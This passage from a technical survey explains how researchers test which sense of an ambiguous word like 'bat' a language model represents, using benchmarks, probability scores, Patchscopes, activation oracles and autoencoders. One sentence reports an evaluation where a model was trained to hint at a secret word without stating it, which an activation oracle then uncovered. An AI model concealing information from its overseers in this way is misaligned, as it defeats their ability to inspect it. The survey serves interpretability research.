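Instead of searching for senses in a finished model, one could build a place for them into its design. An older architecture called the Backpack does this by giving every word a fixed number of "sense vectors", which do not depend on context. To represent position $i$, the model adds up the vectors of all words so far:

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\alpha_{\ell ij}\,C(x_j)_\ell.$$

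Here $C(x_j)_\ell$ is the $\ell$-th sense vector of the word $x_j$, and a transformer computes the weights $\alpha$ from the context. The output scores are a linear function of this sum, so researchers can see directly which words each vector promotes. Having several vectors per word improved prediction. In models of one size, perplexity fell from 38.6 with one vector to 24.1 with the largest number tested.

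The developers found that a word's vectors did not match its dictionary senses. The design allowed one vector for "bat" to hold the animal and another the club, but nothing in training required this. For "science", one vector promotes "fiction", another "replication" and another "religion", though all of these can go with the same sense of the word. Instead, each vector played a similar role in prediction across words. Vector 12 promotes related words, such as "delicious" for "tasty". Vector 14 promotes the objects of verbs, such as "bridges" for "build". Vector 3 promotes what often comes next, such as "cutter" for "pizza", and for "bat" it might well promote "ting", as the layer-9 feature in GPT-2 does.

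## Direct questions and continuations as tests of the sense

Researchers can also use a model's output to judge which sense it has assigned to "bat". They can ask the model a question about the word, or let it continue the text and check which sense the continuation fits. Asking questions doesn't require access to hidden states, so it also works on commercial models with private weights.

### Choosing a definition from a list

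Researchers most often question a model by giving it a sentence and a list of dictionary definitions and asking which definition fits the ambiguous word. Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025) tested models this way in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, using definitions from WordNet. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 82.3, about the same as the best system built for the task, but only 45.6 on a subset of cases that all those systems had failed. Navigli's (2026) survey of the field, *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, notes that a human expert scored 91.3 on a sample of the main test.

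Newer models do better. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, tested 57 models on 4,861 cases. The top three were GPT-5.5 (95.6%), Claude Fable 5 (95.2%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (94.9%), but the differences were too small to rank them reliably.

Part of the improvement comes from better labels. The same GPT-5.5 answers scored 85.4% against the original labels, 91.8% against a corrected version from 2022 and 95.6% after Philippov and colleagues corrected the labels again. To find errors, they ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 and selected the 363 cases in which at least six disagreed with the label. Three lexicographers reviewed these cases, which led to 211 changed labels and 56 deleted cases. Selecting cases this way could favour GPT-5.5, but Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained almost as much from the last correction (3.3 points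 against 3.8). A shared bias is still possible, and nobody reviewed the wrong labels where GPT-5.5 made the same mistake.

Most of the remaining errors concern fine distinctions between senses. When Philippov and colleagues merged WordNet's senses into broader concepts, the top three models reached 98.6% to 98.7%. When the sentence contains a clear cue, such models should almost never confuse the animal sense of "bat" with the club sense.

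Small models can fail this test for reasons other than representing the senses poorly. Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.8%, while always choosing the first definition listed, which is the most frequent sense, would score 61.6%. Yet Ma and colleagues found that its hidden states separated homonyms about as well as those of any decoder model they tested. The two studies used different words, and WordNet's distinctions are much finer, but the format of the question matters too. On CoarseWSD-20, whose nouns have clearly distinct senses, Zhou and colleagues found that a small Mistral model chose the right sense 68.8% of the time when it answered immediately and 89.2% when it first wrote out its reasoning.

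The wording of the question also affects the score. Meconi and colleagues tried 20 versions on six models, and the best and worst versions differed by about 5 points on average. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 66.8 to 72.1 and those of Llama-3.2-1B from 31.2 to 52.5. The smallest model also did much worse when they shuffled the definitions, which suggests that it tended to choose the early options. Philippov and colleagues found no such dependence on order in five leading models. Shuffling the definitions lowered the models' scores by just 0.23 points on average, and they chose the same sense as before in about 96% of cases. Always choosing the first definition in the shuffled list would score only 25.2%.

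### Asking whether two uses match

A second kind of question gives the model two sentences and asks whether "bat" means the same in both. As in WiC, the question doesn't specify how finely to separate senses, and Zhou and colleagues found that models tend to separate them too finely. In their coarse test, half of the pairs had matching senses. Without a list of senses or written reasoning, the six models answered "different" 69% of the time. They were right about 94% of the pairs with different senses but only 56% of those with the same sense. When people examined 120 errors from models that had written out their reasoning, they found 32 in which the model had separated senses too finely and none in which it had done so too coarsely. A model that separates senses too finely might call "He swung the bat" and "The bat cracked" different uses because one is about a movement and the other about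 damage.

One remedy is to ask the model for the word's sense in each sentence separately and let a program compare the two answers. This raised the small Mistral model's score from 61.5% to 82.3%, even though the model had the list of senses and wrote out its reasoning in both versions. The large Llama model's score, already about 95%, fell by almost 2 points.

A yes-or-no answer also hides how close the decision was. *Is It JUST Semantics?* (2025), a study of the word "just", therefore uses the probabilities of the two answers:

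$$H = \ln P(\text{Yes}) - \ln P(\text{No}).$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3 (invented figures), $H$ is 0.69. If the probabilities are 0.89 and 0.01, $H$ is 4.49, although the written answer would be "Yes" in both cases. The study used "bat" and "bank" to check the method, and the models clearly separated the senses of both. The score still depends on the model's threshold for separating senses, so a general tendency to answer "No" lowers it for every pair. Comparing pairs within one model avoids this problem.

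### Ratings that do not match the hidden states

Researchers can also ask a model for a rating instead of a yes or no. Capone, Auriemma and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Disambiguation*, asked three decoder models to rate from 1 to 100 how similar a word's two uses were in each of 236 sentence pairs from Haber and Poesio. They compared these ratings with human ratings and with the cosine similarity of the model's states at the word. The table gives the Spearman correlations for states from the last layer.

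| Model | Model's ratings and human ratings | Cosines and human ratings | Model's ratings and cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The models' ratings moderately tracked human judgements, but the cosines between hidden states had almost no relation to either. Capone and colleagues suspect that the state at a single token represents related senses poorly. The cosines' weak correlations cannot be mainly due to hidden states lying in a narrow cone, because Mistral's correlations were no better than Gemma's, even though the average cosine between random tokens was only 0.14 in Mistral and 0.75 in Gemma.

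The choice of states offers a simpler explanation for the gap. Many of the sentences begin with "The" and the noun, so a decoder model has no cue to its sense when it first reads the word. Capone and colleagues solved this by having the model repeat both sentences at the start of its answer and reading the states there. But they used only the last layer and the average of the last four layers. While a model copies a sentence, its last layers have to predict the next word, so the states at "newspaper" will differ if the next word is "fired" in one sentence and "got" in the other, whether or not the sense is the same. Ma and colleagues found that Llama models separated senses best in the first two fifths of their layers. Scott and colleagues similarly attribute the gap to late layers, in which states grow more alike while predictions diverge.

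The model gave its rating only after repeating the sentences and explaining how the two uses differed. Capone and colleagues chose this order because ratings given first were often the same for every pair and did not fit the reasons that followed. But it means that the rating can depend on an explanation the model had not yet written when it produced the states. The near-zero correlations therefore show that late states at the word poorly predict an answer the model works out later. They do not show that the ratings are unrelated to the model's internal representation of the senses. The study also provides little evidence about words like "bat", because only 11 of the pairs contained homonyms.

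### What the question adds

A direct question can supply some of the information it is supposed to test. If the question lists "flying mammal" and "club for hitting a ball", the model does not have to recall that "bat" has these two senses. Philippov and colleagues therefore describe their scores as upper limits on what the models could do without the list.

A model may not even need the ambiguous word to choose the right sense. Navigli describes an experiment in which another team replaced the word with a made-up one and kept the original word's senses as the options. GPT-4 still chose correctly about 56% of the time, compared with about 70% in an ordinary multiple-choice test. Navigli takes the drop as a sign that models rely on familiar words. The result also shows that a model can often answer by fitting definitions to the sentence. If "blick" replaces "bat" in "In the cave he fed the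 blick", a reader can choose the mammal over the club without knowing the word.

A direct question can also prompt the model to analyze the word again. *Can LLMs assist with Ambiguity?* (2024) instructs the model to examine the keywords around the ambiguous word and the overall topic of the sentence before choosing a sense. This is sensible for getting a correct label, but if the aim is to find out how the model interpreted the word while reading, the answer may reflect an analysis it would not otherwise have made.

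The question comes after the sentence, so the answer can draw on all of it. When asked about "The bat flew", a decoder model can use "flew", which comes too late to affect its state at "bat". A correct answer therefore shows that the model can determine the sense from the whole text, but not that it had already done so at "bat". A wrong answer is hard to interpret, since the model may have identified the sense but failed to answer in the required format. Capone and colleagues cite Hu and Levy's finding that a model's answers to questions do not always agree with the probabilities it assigns to text.

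### Letting the text run on

Continuations avoid some of these problems because the prompt doesn't mention senses. The simplest method is to give the model a sentence such as "In the cave he saw the bat" and sample many continuations. A person then reads each one and notes whether "bat" must mean the animal, must mean the club, or could mean either.

Suppose that 45 of 100 continuations of a prompt containing "bat" fit only the animal, 5 fit only the club and 50 fit both (invented figures). The results should include both the share of unambiguous continuations that fit the animal (90%) and the share of all continuations that fit both senses (50%).

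Longer continuations leave the sense unclear less often, but each sampled word becomes part of the context for the next. Once the model has generated "its wings", the rest of the text will probably be about an animal, whatever the model predicted before those words. Many short samples therefore give a better estimate of the model's predictions at "bat" than a few long ones.

The sampling settings can also distort the proportions. Many programs sharpen the probabilities through a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If "flapped" had a probability of 0.6 and "splintered" 0.4, they would become 0.69 and 0.31. Some programs also drop unlikely tokens, which could make the rarer sense disappear. A temperature of 1 with no tokens dropped reproduces the model's own probabilities. A model not trained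 for conversation is easier to test, because a chat model may reply to an unfinished sentence instead of continuing it.

### A score from the probabilities

A researcher who can read the model's probabilities does not need to sample the next word. They can choose one set of words that fit only the animal and another that fit only the club, then add up the probabilities in each set. Oh and colleagues used the same kind of sum for the two readings of an idiom. The next word after "bat" is often a comma or "and", so it helps to add a short frame that leads to a more informative word. After "In the cave he saw the bat. The bat's", "wings" would point to the animal and "handle" to the club.

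Let $P_A(c)$ be the total probability of the animal words after context $c$ and $P_C(c)$ that of the club words, and let $n$ be a neutral context, such as "In the morning he saw the bat", with the same frame. The score is

$$S(c)=\ln\frac{P_A(c)}{P_C(c)}-\ln\frac{P_A(n)}{P_C(n)}.$$

Suppose the animal words have a total probability of 0.30 in the cave sentence and the club words 0.03, while in the neutral sentence the totals are 0.12 and 0.06. The ratio of the animal total to the club total is 10 in the cave sentence and 2 in the neutral one, and the natural logarithms of these ratios are 2.30 and 0.69. The score is 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61, which means the ratio is five times as high in the cave sentence as in the neutral one. If the totals in a dugout sentence were 0.05 and 0.20, its score would be −1.39 − 0.69 = −2.08.

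Subtracting the neutral ratio matters because the two sets of words are never perfectly matched. "Wings" may simply be a more common word than "handle", or writers may mention a bat's wings more often than its handle. To see what the subtraction removes, imagine that the model gives a weight $q$ to the animal sense and $1-q$ to the club, and mixes the predictions that go with each. If the animal words have a total probability of $a$ when the bat is an animal, and the club words have $b$ when it is a club, then

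$$\ln\frac{P_A}{P_C}=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}+\ln\frac{a}{b}.$$

The last term depends on the choice of words, not on the weights of the senses. If it is the same in both contexts, it cancels, and the score is the change in the log odds of the animal sense. In the example, if $a$ and $b$ are equal, the animal sense's weight rises from 0.67 to 0.91. If $a$ is twice $b$, the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.83. The score is 1.61 in both cases. A real model might not compute its predictions by mixing two senses like this, but the equation shows that the score relies on the last term staying the same across contexts.

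The score measures how far the context moved the prediction, so a high value does not mean that the model has committed to a sense. If the animal words started at one hundredth of the probability of the club words and rose to one tenth, the score would be 2.30, but the club words would still be ten times as probable. The uncorrected ratio in the context is more relevant to commitment, and so is whether it stays high at later words. The researcher should also report the total probability of each set. Totals of 0.0030 and 0.0003 have the same ratio as 0.30 and 0.03, but with the smaller totals more than 99% of the prediction lies outside both sets, and small fluctuations can change the result.

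### Choosing the words and the frames

A diagnostic word has to exclude the other sense, and some plausible choices don't. "Flew" fits both senses of "bat", since a club can fly out of a batter's hands. After "The bat's", "grip" could mean part of the club or the animal's hold on a branch. People can test the candidates by reading each completed sentence and saying which senses are possible. "Wings" and "ears" should indicate only the animal, and "handle" only the club.

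Both sets should contain the same kind of word. If one consisted of plural nouns and the other of verbs, a change in grammar could look like a change in sense. Each set should also contain several words, because a model may divide the probability of the animal sense among "mammal", "animal" and "creature". Words from the prompt are a poor choice, since models often repeat earlier words. If the tokenizer splits a word, the researcher has to multiply the probabilities of its pieces, because the first piece's probability also includes other words that begin with it.

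Oh and colleagues' paraphrase method for idioms can also supply candidate words, by replacing "bat" with "flying mammal" or "wooden club". The test should use different sentences, because some words will end up in the sets only through accidents in the sentences used to find them.

The frame can also favour one sense. "It was made of" presupposes an object, and "It was hungry because" an animal. "The bat is a kind of" is less obviously biased and leads to a category, such as "mammal" or "club", but it sounds like the start of an encyclopedia entry, which may be more common for the animal. Subtracting the neutral ratio corrects for this if the bias is the same in every context. Like the PS-Eval template, this frame also repeats "bat" after the whole sentence, so the result reflects the model's predictions after the complete text, not which sense it represented at the first "bat".

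Translation can also serve as a frame. After the English cave sentence, the researcher could add the start of a Spanish translation, "En la cueva vio el". The next word should be "murciélago" if the bat is an animal and "bate" if it is a club. Both words are masculine, so "el" fits either one. According to Navigli, GPT-4 gave suitable translations of the ambiguous words in one specially designed test only about 70% of the time, and most failures involved less common senses. Errors may also come from a weak command of the other language, so the researcher should not rely on this frame alone.

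Several frames are necessary because no single one is neutral. Each needs its own neutral ratio, and the researcher should report the scores separately before averaging them. Suppose three frames give scores of 1.6, 1.4 and −0.3. Two show a clear preference for the animal and the third shows none, but the average of 0.9 looks like a moderate preference. The third frame may contain a bad diagnostic word, or the preference may depend on the wording of the other two.

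### When the continuation follows the topic

A continuation may mention animals because the text is about a cave, even if the model takes "bat" to mean a club. After "In the cave the batter dropped his bat", a model might continue with "and the noise woke the colony on the ceiling". The continuation is about animals, but the bat in the original sentence is still a club. People who label sampled continuations should therefore decide what the original "bat" refers to, not what the continuation is about.

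The log ratio has the same weakness. The subtraction in the equation above works only if $a/b$ stays the same, but a cave in the context may make wings more worth mentioning even if the weight of the animal sense does not change. Doubling $a/b$ in this way would add 0.69 to the score. Frames such as "The bat's" reduce the problem because the next word has to describe the bat, whereas a frame such as "Then he noticed" lets the model name anything that might be in a cave.

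As a control, the researcher calculates the score for "In the cave he saw the coat. The coat's", using the same diagnostic words and again comparing with a neutral sentence. If the cave raises the score of the animal words after "coat" by 0.40 (an invented figure), only about 1.21 of the original 1.61 is specific to "bat". The researcher must drop any diagnostic word that also suits the control noun, such as "fur", since a coat can have fur.

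Sentences that share a place but differ in their verb are a stricter test, because the researcher can directly compare the log ratios for "In the cave he fed the bat" and "In the cave he swung the bat". Each verb brings in its own topic, but it is also the actual evidence for the sense. A frame about the bat's parts shows whether the model applies that evidence to the bat.

### Substitutes and generated definitions

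Some methods use a model to predict words that could replace an ambiguous word such as "bat". If the model interprets "bat" as the club, it might predict "stick" or "racket", and if it interprets it as the animal, it might predict "bird" or "creature". Mosolova and colleagues describe one such method, by Amrami and Goldberg from 2019. It collects BERT's substitutes for each occurrence of a word and groups the occurrences whose substitutes are similar, so it needs no list of senses.

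If BERT filled the blank in "In the cave he saw the …" without being given the missing word, "bat", it might suggest "light" or "entrance". These words fit the sentence but don't show which sense of "bat" is meant. Amrami and Goldberg improved the substitutes with patterns that relate two similar words. For example, a researcher could keep "bat" in the sentence and have BERT complete "the bat and other …", where words of the same kind fit best.

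On Mosolova and colleagues' SemCor data, the substitute method scored 71.0 using BERT. GPT-4o, a much newer and larger model, scored lower when it sorted the sentences directly. Putting all of a word's occurrences in one group scored higher than both.

A definition gives a fuller answer than a substitute. Meconi and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B to define words in context, explain them freely and write new examples, and people judged the results. Accuracy reached 98% for free explanations, far above GPT-4o's 82.3 for choosing from a list, but the two tasks have different standards. A judge can accept any explanation that fits the sentence, so "a small flying mammal" would be enough for "bat", whereas a list may contain several similar definitions of which only one counts as correct.

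Generated definitions can also describe senses that no dictionary contains. *Explaining novel senses using definition generation with open language models* (2025) gives a model several uses of a word in a new sense and has it write the definition. Mosolova and colleagues mention another study that generates a definition for each occurrence and groups the occurrences by the similarity of their definitions. These groups are easier to interpret than groups of hidden states because the definitions show why two occurrences were grouped together. But a mistaken definition puts the occurrence in the wrong group, even if the hidden state distinguished the sense correctly.

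The wording of the request also affects how many definitions a model gives. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) found that when GPT-4o mini gave more than one definition, it averaged between 3.1 and 3.9, depending on the language, but only 2.2 to 2.5 when asked for simple language, and about 2 when asked to explain the word as if to a five-year-old. A model may therefore leave out a sense of "bat" because of the requested style rather than a lack of knowledge.

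Like any answer to a question, a definition generated from text draws on the whole sentence, including cues after "bat". To find out what the state at "bat" contains, researchers have to decode the definition from that state alone.

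## Turning a single hidden state into text

Researchers can take the hidden state at "bat" in "In the cave he saw the bat", insert it into a new prompt that doesn't mention a cave, and have the model describe it. This tests what the hidden state conveys by itself. If the model describes two hidden states for "bat" differently in the same prompt, naming the animal for one and the club for the other, the difference must come from the hidden states.

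### Patchscopes step by step

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, gave this method its general form. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt, here the cave sentence, and saves the state at "bat" from one layer, the source layer. The researcher then runs the model on a target prompt such as "The meaning of X is". At a chosen target layer, the saved vector replaces the state at the target position, which is the placeholder "X":

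$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\,\ell^*} \leftarrow f\bigl(h_i^{\ell}\bigr).$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the state at position $i$ and source layer $\ell$, $i^*$ is the target position, and $\ell^*$ is the target layer. The mapping $f$ usually leaves the vector unchanged, but it can also adjust it, for example when a different model generates the description. The layers above $\ell^*$ then run as usual, and the model continues the text from "is".

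The replacement works as in ordinary activation patching, but the researcher reads the text the model generates instead of measuring a change in the original task. The logit lens is the special case where the target layer is the last one, so no layers remain to process the state.

After the hidden state is moved, nothing else from the cave sentence can reach the model. But the remaining layers can still add information to the state, so Ghandeharioun and colleagues claim only that the information can be decoded with the help of those layers, not that the state stores all of it.

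A description could reveal a sense that the researcher had not considered, such as a player's turn "at bat", whereas a probe can only choose among labels fixed in advance. The method also needs no training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used it to extract facts, such as a country's currency, from states of GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. The method clearly beat a linear probe on six of twelve tasks and did about as well on five others. But its answer counted as correct if it appeared within 20 tokens for any target layer, while the probe had a single attempt. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples to train a probe on.

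### Following a word through the layers

Repeating the procedure for each source layer shows how the description develops. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did this in the model Vicuna 13B for the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". The text generated from layers 1 and 2 described a country in the United Kingdom, the text from layer 4 described a title held by queens and other female sovereigns, and the text from layer 6 described Diana herself.

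In a hypothetical sweep for "bat" in a sentence about a dugout, the output might be "a flying mammal" at the early layers and "a club used in baseball" from layer 8 onwards. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) ran a real sweep in *Racing Thoughts* on the 20 nouns of CoarseWSD-20. They wrote two cues to place before each noun, such as "I am holding a fishing rod" and "I am trying to make a deposit" for "bank".

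They took the noun's state from every second layer of Gemma-2-9b and inserted it at layer 3 as the model processed the prompt "Tell me about X X X". They then had the model complete a reply that began "Sure! In this context, the word refers to". The table summarises some of their examples.

| Word and intended sense | Layer 0 or 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bow", ribbon | Bow and arrow | Bow and arrow | Decorative knot |
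| "club", building | Club Penguin, an online game | Social club | Nightclub |
| "spring", source of water | Spring Framework, a software package | The season | Natural source of water |

The first column shows what the model writes before context has had much effect, if any. The model names something that fits the word form, sometimes a product that no dictionary lists. The layer-6 description of "spring" is also odd because it adds that the word does not mean a natural water source. The target prompt does not mention water, so the hidden state may already have contained some of that sense, or the model may have listed it as a familiar alternative.

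Lepori and colleagues counted a description as correct only if another model, PaLM 2, judged that it referred to the intended sense and not to the other one. Each condition had 120 cases. The intended sense tended to appear at later layers when the prompt also contained unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. It also appeared less often in cases where Gemma went on to answer a question about the noun's sense incorrectly. This link to Gemma's behaviour suggests that the descriptions are more than guesses.

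A case counted as correct at a given layer if the description was right at that layer or any earlier one, so the scores do not show how reliable a single description is. If each description had an independent 10% chance of matching the intended sense, 88% of cases would count as correct after 20 layers. Descriptions from neighbouring layers are not independent, and the same rule applied with and without the extra sentences, so the delay is still informative. But the scores cannot show whether a description later switched back to the wrong sense.

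Lepori and colleagues also tested whether a better-resolved state would improve the answers. On a set of prompts where Gemma answered half of the question pairs correctly, they copied the noun's state from a later layer into an earlier one. Trying many pairs of layers for each question raised accuracy by more than 30%. Adding random noise to the state, with 20 attempts per layer, helped far less, so the gain did not come only from making many attempts.

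### Pictures of homonyms

*The Elephant in the Question* reports a more controlled test on homonyms, though its output is images rather than text. The test uses models that process text and generate images. It replaces the hidden state at "thing" in "a photo of a thing" with the hidden state of a word, and the model generates an image from the result.

Each of 20 homonyms appeared twice in one sentence, after a different cue each time, as in "a whiskered seal" and "a red wax seal". Reversing the order gave a second sentence for each word. A sentence counted as a success only if the pictures for both occurrences showed the right meaning, according to at least two of three judging models, which saw only the pictures. Averaged over the two orders, three image models each succeeded on 15 of the 20 words and a fourth on 12.5. Two others, which generate an image piece by piece, succeeded on 12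 and 11.5.

To estimate chance, the experimenters randomly swapped the labels of the two meanings and scored the pictures again. The first four models then scored between 6 and 7.5 words, almost exactly half their real scores. This implies the pictures almost never showed the two meanings the wrong way round. The failures must mostly have been sentences in which at least one picture showed neither meaning clearly, or both showed the same one.

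The sentence's overall topic cannot explain these results, since both senses occur in the same sentence. By the second occurrence, the models had processed cues for both meanings, yet three of them still succeeded in 29 to 33 of 40 sentences, compared with 34 to 36 at the first. The hidden state might still encode the nearby word "whiskered" separately from any sense of "seal". A matching test with "a whiskered coat" would show how much that word contributes.

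### Amplifying a weak component

A description may omit the word's sense because the sense makes up too small a part of the vector. *Superscopes* (Jacobi and Niv, 2025) multiplies a vector by a factor $\alpha$ before inserting it. It mainly applies this to the output of a feed-forward block, which Patchscopes rarely describes sensibly by itself. For the token "Wales" in a prompt about a British princess, the original output gave "Tesla, Car Company", while the amplified one gave "Royalty Title of a Woman".

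Amplification multiplies every part of the vector by the same factor, so it does not favour the sense. If the state at "bat" has a large part for the word form and a small one for the club, their ratio stays the same. Most current models also normalise a vector before each block reads it, which removes the factor. Amplification then only makes what later blocks add smaller relative to the inserted state. To strengthen the sense relative to the word form, a researcher could subtract the average of all "bat" states, amplify the remainder and add the average back. This would also strengthen information about the cave, so the researcher would still need a control word.

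Choosing the factor $\alpha$ is also difficult. Jacobi and Niv warn that too large a factor distorts the vector, and their software tries several factors and selects one by cosine similarity. A researcher who picked the factor that gave the most plausible description of "bat" would be favoring the result they expected. The researcher should choose the factor using other words and keep it fixed for "bat".

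### Models trained to describe vectors

Before Patchscopes, researchers had trained separate systems to connect vectors with dictionary definitions. Chang and Chen (2019), in *What Does This Word Mean?*, used contextual vectors from ELMo and BERT. Tseng, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Vec2Gloss*, trained a model to generate a definition from such a vector. Either approach could turn a "bat" vector into "nocturnal flying mammal". But if the training data include definitions of "bat", the system may recognise the word and reproduce one of them. A fair test therefore excludes every example of the word from the training data.

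More recent systems train a language model to answer arbitrary questions about a vector. In LatentQA, the first such system, each training example contains a saved state, a question about it and the correct answer. In their survey of these methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a prompt with an instruction to reply with "a brief sense of triumphant hubris", which the answering model learns to report from the state alone.

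Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions about texts and a task in which the model predicts up to 20 words or word pieces before or after the saved states. They add the vector $v$ to the placeholder's state $h$ instead of replacing it:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

This gives the added vector the same length as the state already there, so multiplying $v$ by a factor, as in Superscopes, would have no effect. The researcher could insert the saved state for "bat" and ask the model, "Is this word about an animal?"

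Their evaluations did not include the senses of ambiguous words. In one, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal states. The prompts did not contain the word, so the oracle could not have found it by reconstructing them.

Reconstruction is a more serious problem for "bat". An oracle that has learned to predict earlier words may recover "cave" from the state at "bat" and infer from it that "bat" means the animal. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this confound, along with vague and invented answers, and Barez and colleagues call the confound severe and widespread in existing describers. The 2026 paper proposes, among other changes, feeding in states from several positions. That may improve the answers, but if one of those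 states came from "cave", the answer would not show what the state at "bat" contains on its own.

A natural language autoencoder has a different training goal. One model, the verbalizer, turns a state into a description, and another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector that should match the original state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that ordinary English replaces the list of features in a sparse autoencoder. Both models first train on Claude's summaries of the preceding text. A description of "bat" might therefore mention a cave because it summarises the sentence, whether or not the state identifies the animal.

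A description can leave out the word's sense and still produce a good reconstruction. If the hidden states for "bat" the animal and "bat" the club have a cosine similarity of 0.98, a vector close to one state is also close to the other, so the description "the word 'bat'" could be enough for a good reconstruction.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers some evidence that descriptions contain more than the describing model would infer from the text. The paper describes an autoencoder trained on single states from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B then had to infer facts that the source text does not state, such as the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 ways of phrasing the request, it was more accurate from descriptions of four to eight states than from the text itself. A similar comparison for homonyms would be harder to interpret, because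 current models usually identify the sense from the text alone.

### The default sense of the receiving prompt

A model that completes "The meaning of X is" already favours some answers over others. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects descriptions of colour. They ran four models on sentences such as "Here is a purple broccoli", moved the state at "broccoli" into a new prompt and asked whether the colour was green or purple. The models often answered "green". Across the models, faithful answers were about 12% to 28% less common for nouns with a strong usual colour than for other nouns. Similarly, the state at "bat" in a sentence where it means a club could produce "flying mammal" if that is how the model usually describes "bat".

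Gong and colleagues correct for the preference by running the target prompt a second time with the ordinary word in place of the inserted state. If $z_{\text{state}}$ and $z_{\text{word}}$ are the logits from the two runs, they compute

$$z = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{state}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{word}},$$

where $\alpha$ here sets the strength of the correction. This improved results by up to 33% in relative terms.

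Suppose that after the prompt "The meaning of bat is", the model assigns a logit of 3 to "mammal" and 1 to "club". Inserting a hidden state for the club sense changes these to 2.5 and 2.2, so the model still outputs "mammal". With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected logits are 2.0 and 3.4, and the output becomes "club". But if the inserted vector contained no information and gave both words a logit of 1, the corrected logits would be −1 and 1, and the output would also be "club". The correction can therefore favor the rarer sense even when the vector contains no information about the word's meaning.

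Comparing two states in the same prompt cancels out any preference that the prompt adds equally to both results. The researcher inserts the state at "bat" from "In the cave he fed the bat", then the one from "In the cave he swung the bat", and each time measures the log ratio of the probability of animal words to that of club words. If the ratios are 3.0 and 1.0, the model will probably write "mammal" both times, but the difference of 2.0 shows that the states affected the prediction.

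States from neutral sentences, such as "In the morning he saw the bat", show which description appears by default. These states may already be closer to one sense than the other. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) studied invented words that each combined the meanings of two real words. In neutral sentences, the invented words' states were more similar to those of the more frequent real word. If "bat" is described as "flying mammal" by default, this may therefore be due to the state at "bat" as well as the prompt.

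### What the later layers do with an unfamiliar state

Some details in a description, such as the fact that bats navigate by echo, come from the describing model's general knowledge. These details don't interfere with identifying the sense, because both matched states pass through the same layers. However, those layers, like a large probe, may resolve the sense by combining traces of "bat" and "cave" that the original run had not yet combined. Lepori and colleagues always inserted states at layer 3, which left nearly the whole model to process them. Their descriptions may therefore show the intended sense at an earlier source layer than the one where the original run resolved it.

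Inserting the state later leaves less processing, but as the model writes, each new token can also attend to the placeholder's states below the target layer, which still represent "X". Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted each state at the layer it came from, and they suspect that attention to these lower states is why their descriptions improved over the first five layers and then slowly got worse. A researcher should therefore try several target layers. If the description changes from the mammal to the club at the same source layer whichever target layer is used, the change is less likely to be an artefact of where the state was inserted.

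Barez and colleagues point out that an inserted state may also be unlike anything the model normally has in that place. *The Elephant in the Question* tried to reduce this mismatch by shifting and scaling each state to match typical values at the target layer. In a further test on 40 homonyms in three models, the adjusted states gave both meanings correctly in 145 of 240 sentences, slightly fewer than the 154 for states copied unchanged. The adjustment did help with objects that a question described without naming (33 of 104, compared with 26 without it). The mismatch was therefore not a major obstacle for homonyms in those models, though drawing and writing may differ in this.

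The choice of target layer mattered much more. In one model, the states of all 12 ordinary nouns tested produced recognisable pictures at layer 8, but none did from layer 16 onwards. A failed description therefore does not show that the state lacks the sense. Before drawing that conclusion, researchers should check that the same settings work for unambiguous words such as "dog" and "hammer".

### Controls for a "bat" experiment

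Inserting a small set of hidden states distinguishes between most of these explanations. The target prompt, target layer and sampling settings should be the same for every state.

| Inserted state | What it checks |
|---|---|
| "bat" from a sentence with the same place but the other sense | Whether the sense changes the description |
| "bat" from a neutral sentence | Which sense appears by default |
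| "coat" from the cave sentence | Whether the place alone produces animal descriptions |
| "bat" from another sentence with the same sense | How much the description varies for other reasons |
| A random vector of typical length | What the model writes without any information |

The random vector is especially useful with a trained describer, because training may have taught the describer to answer any input confidently. If it answers "a small flying animal" for random vectors about as often as for the cave state, that answer is not evidence about the cave state. Random vectors are also far from any normal state, so a describer could pass this check by detecting that they are unusual and still guess when given a real state. The state at "coat" is a harder test because it is normal.

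As with direct questions about a text, the prompt for a trained describer should not name the two senses, at least at first, because the describer could then give one of them even for the hidden state of an unrelated word such as "coat". An open question such as "What does this word refer to?" lets the describer give an answer that fits neither sense. Whoever labels the descriptions should see them in random order, without the source sentences, and be able to mark them as unclear.

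## Cues that are missing, conflicting or come after the word

The sentence "He saw a bat" contains no cue that favors the animal over the club, but a decoder model must still compute a hidden state at "bat" and a probability for every possible next token. Many longer sentences also lack a clear cue until after the ambiguous word. In "The brown bat hangs upside down", a sentence Scott and colleagues used, "brown" could also describe a wooden club, so a decoder model processes "bat" before it reaches the clear cue, "hangs upside down".

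### What the state might contain

Without a cue, the dominant sense may win, so that the state resembles one from a cave sentence. Both senses may instead stay active at once, or the state may be neutral, representing a noun spelled "bat" and little about either meaning. The last two cases are easy to confuse, as these invented amounts of an animal component and a club component show:

| Possibility | Animal | Club | Animal minus club |
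|---|---|---|---|
| The dominant sense wins | 1 | 0 | 1 |
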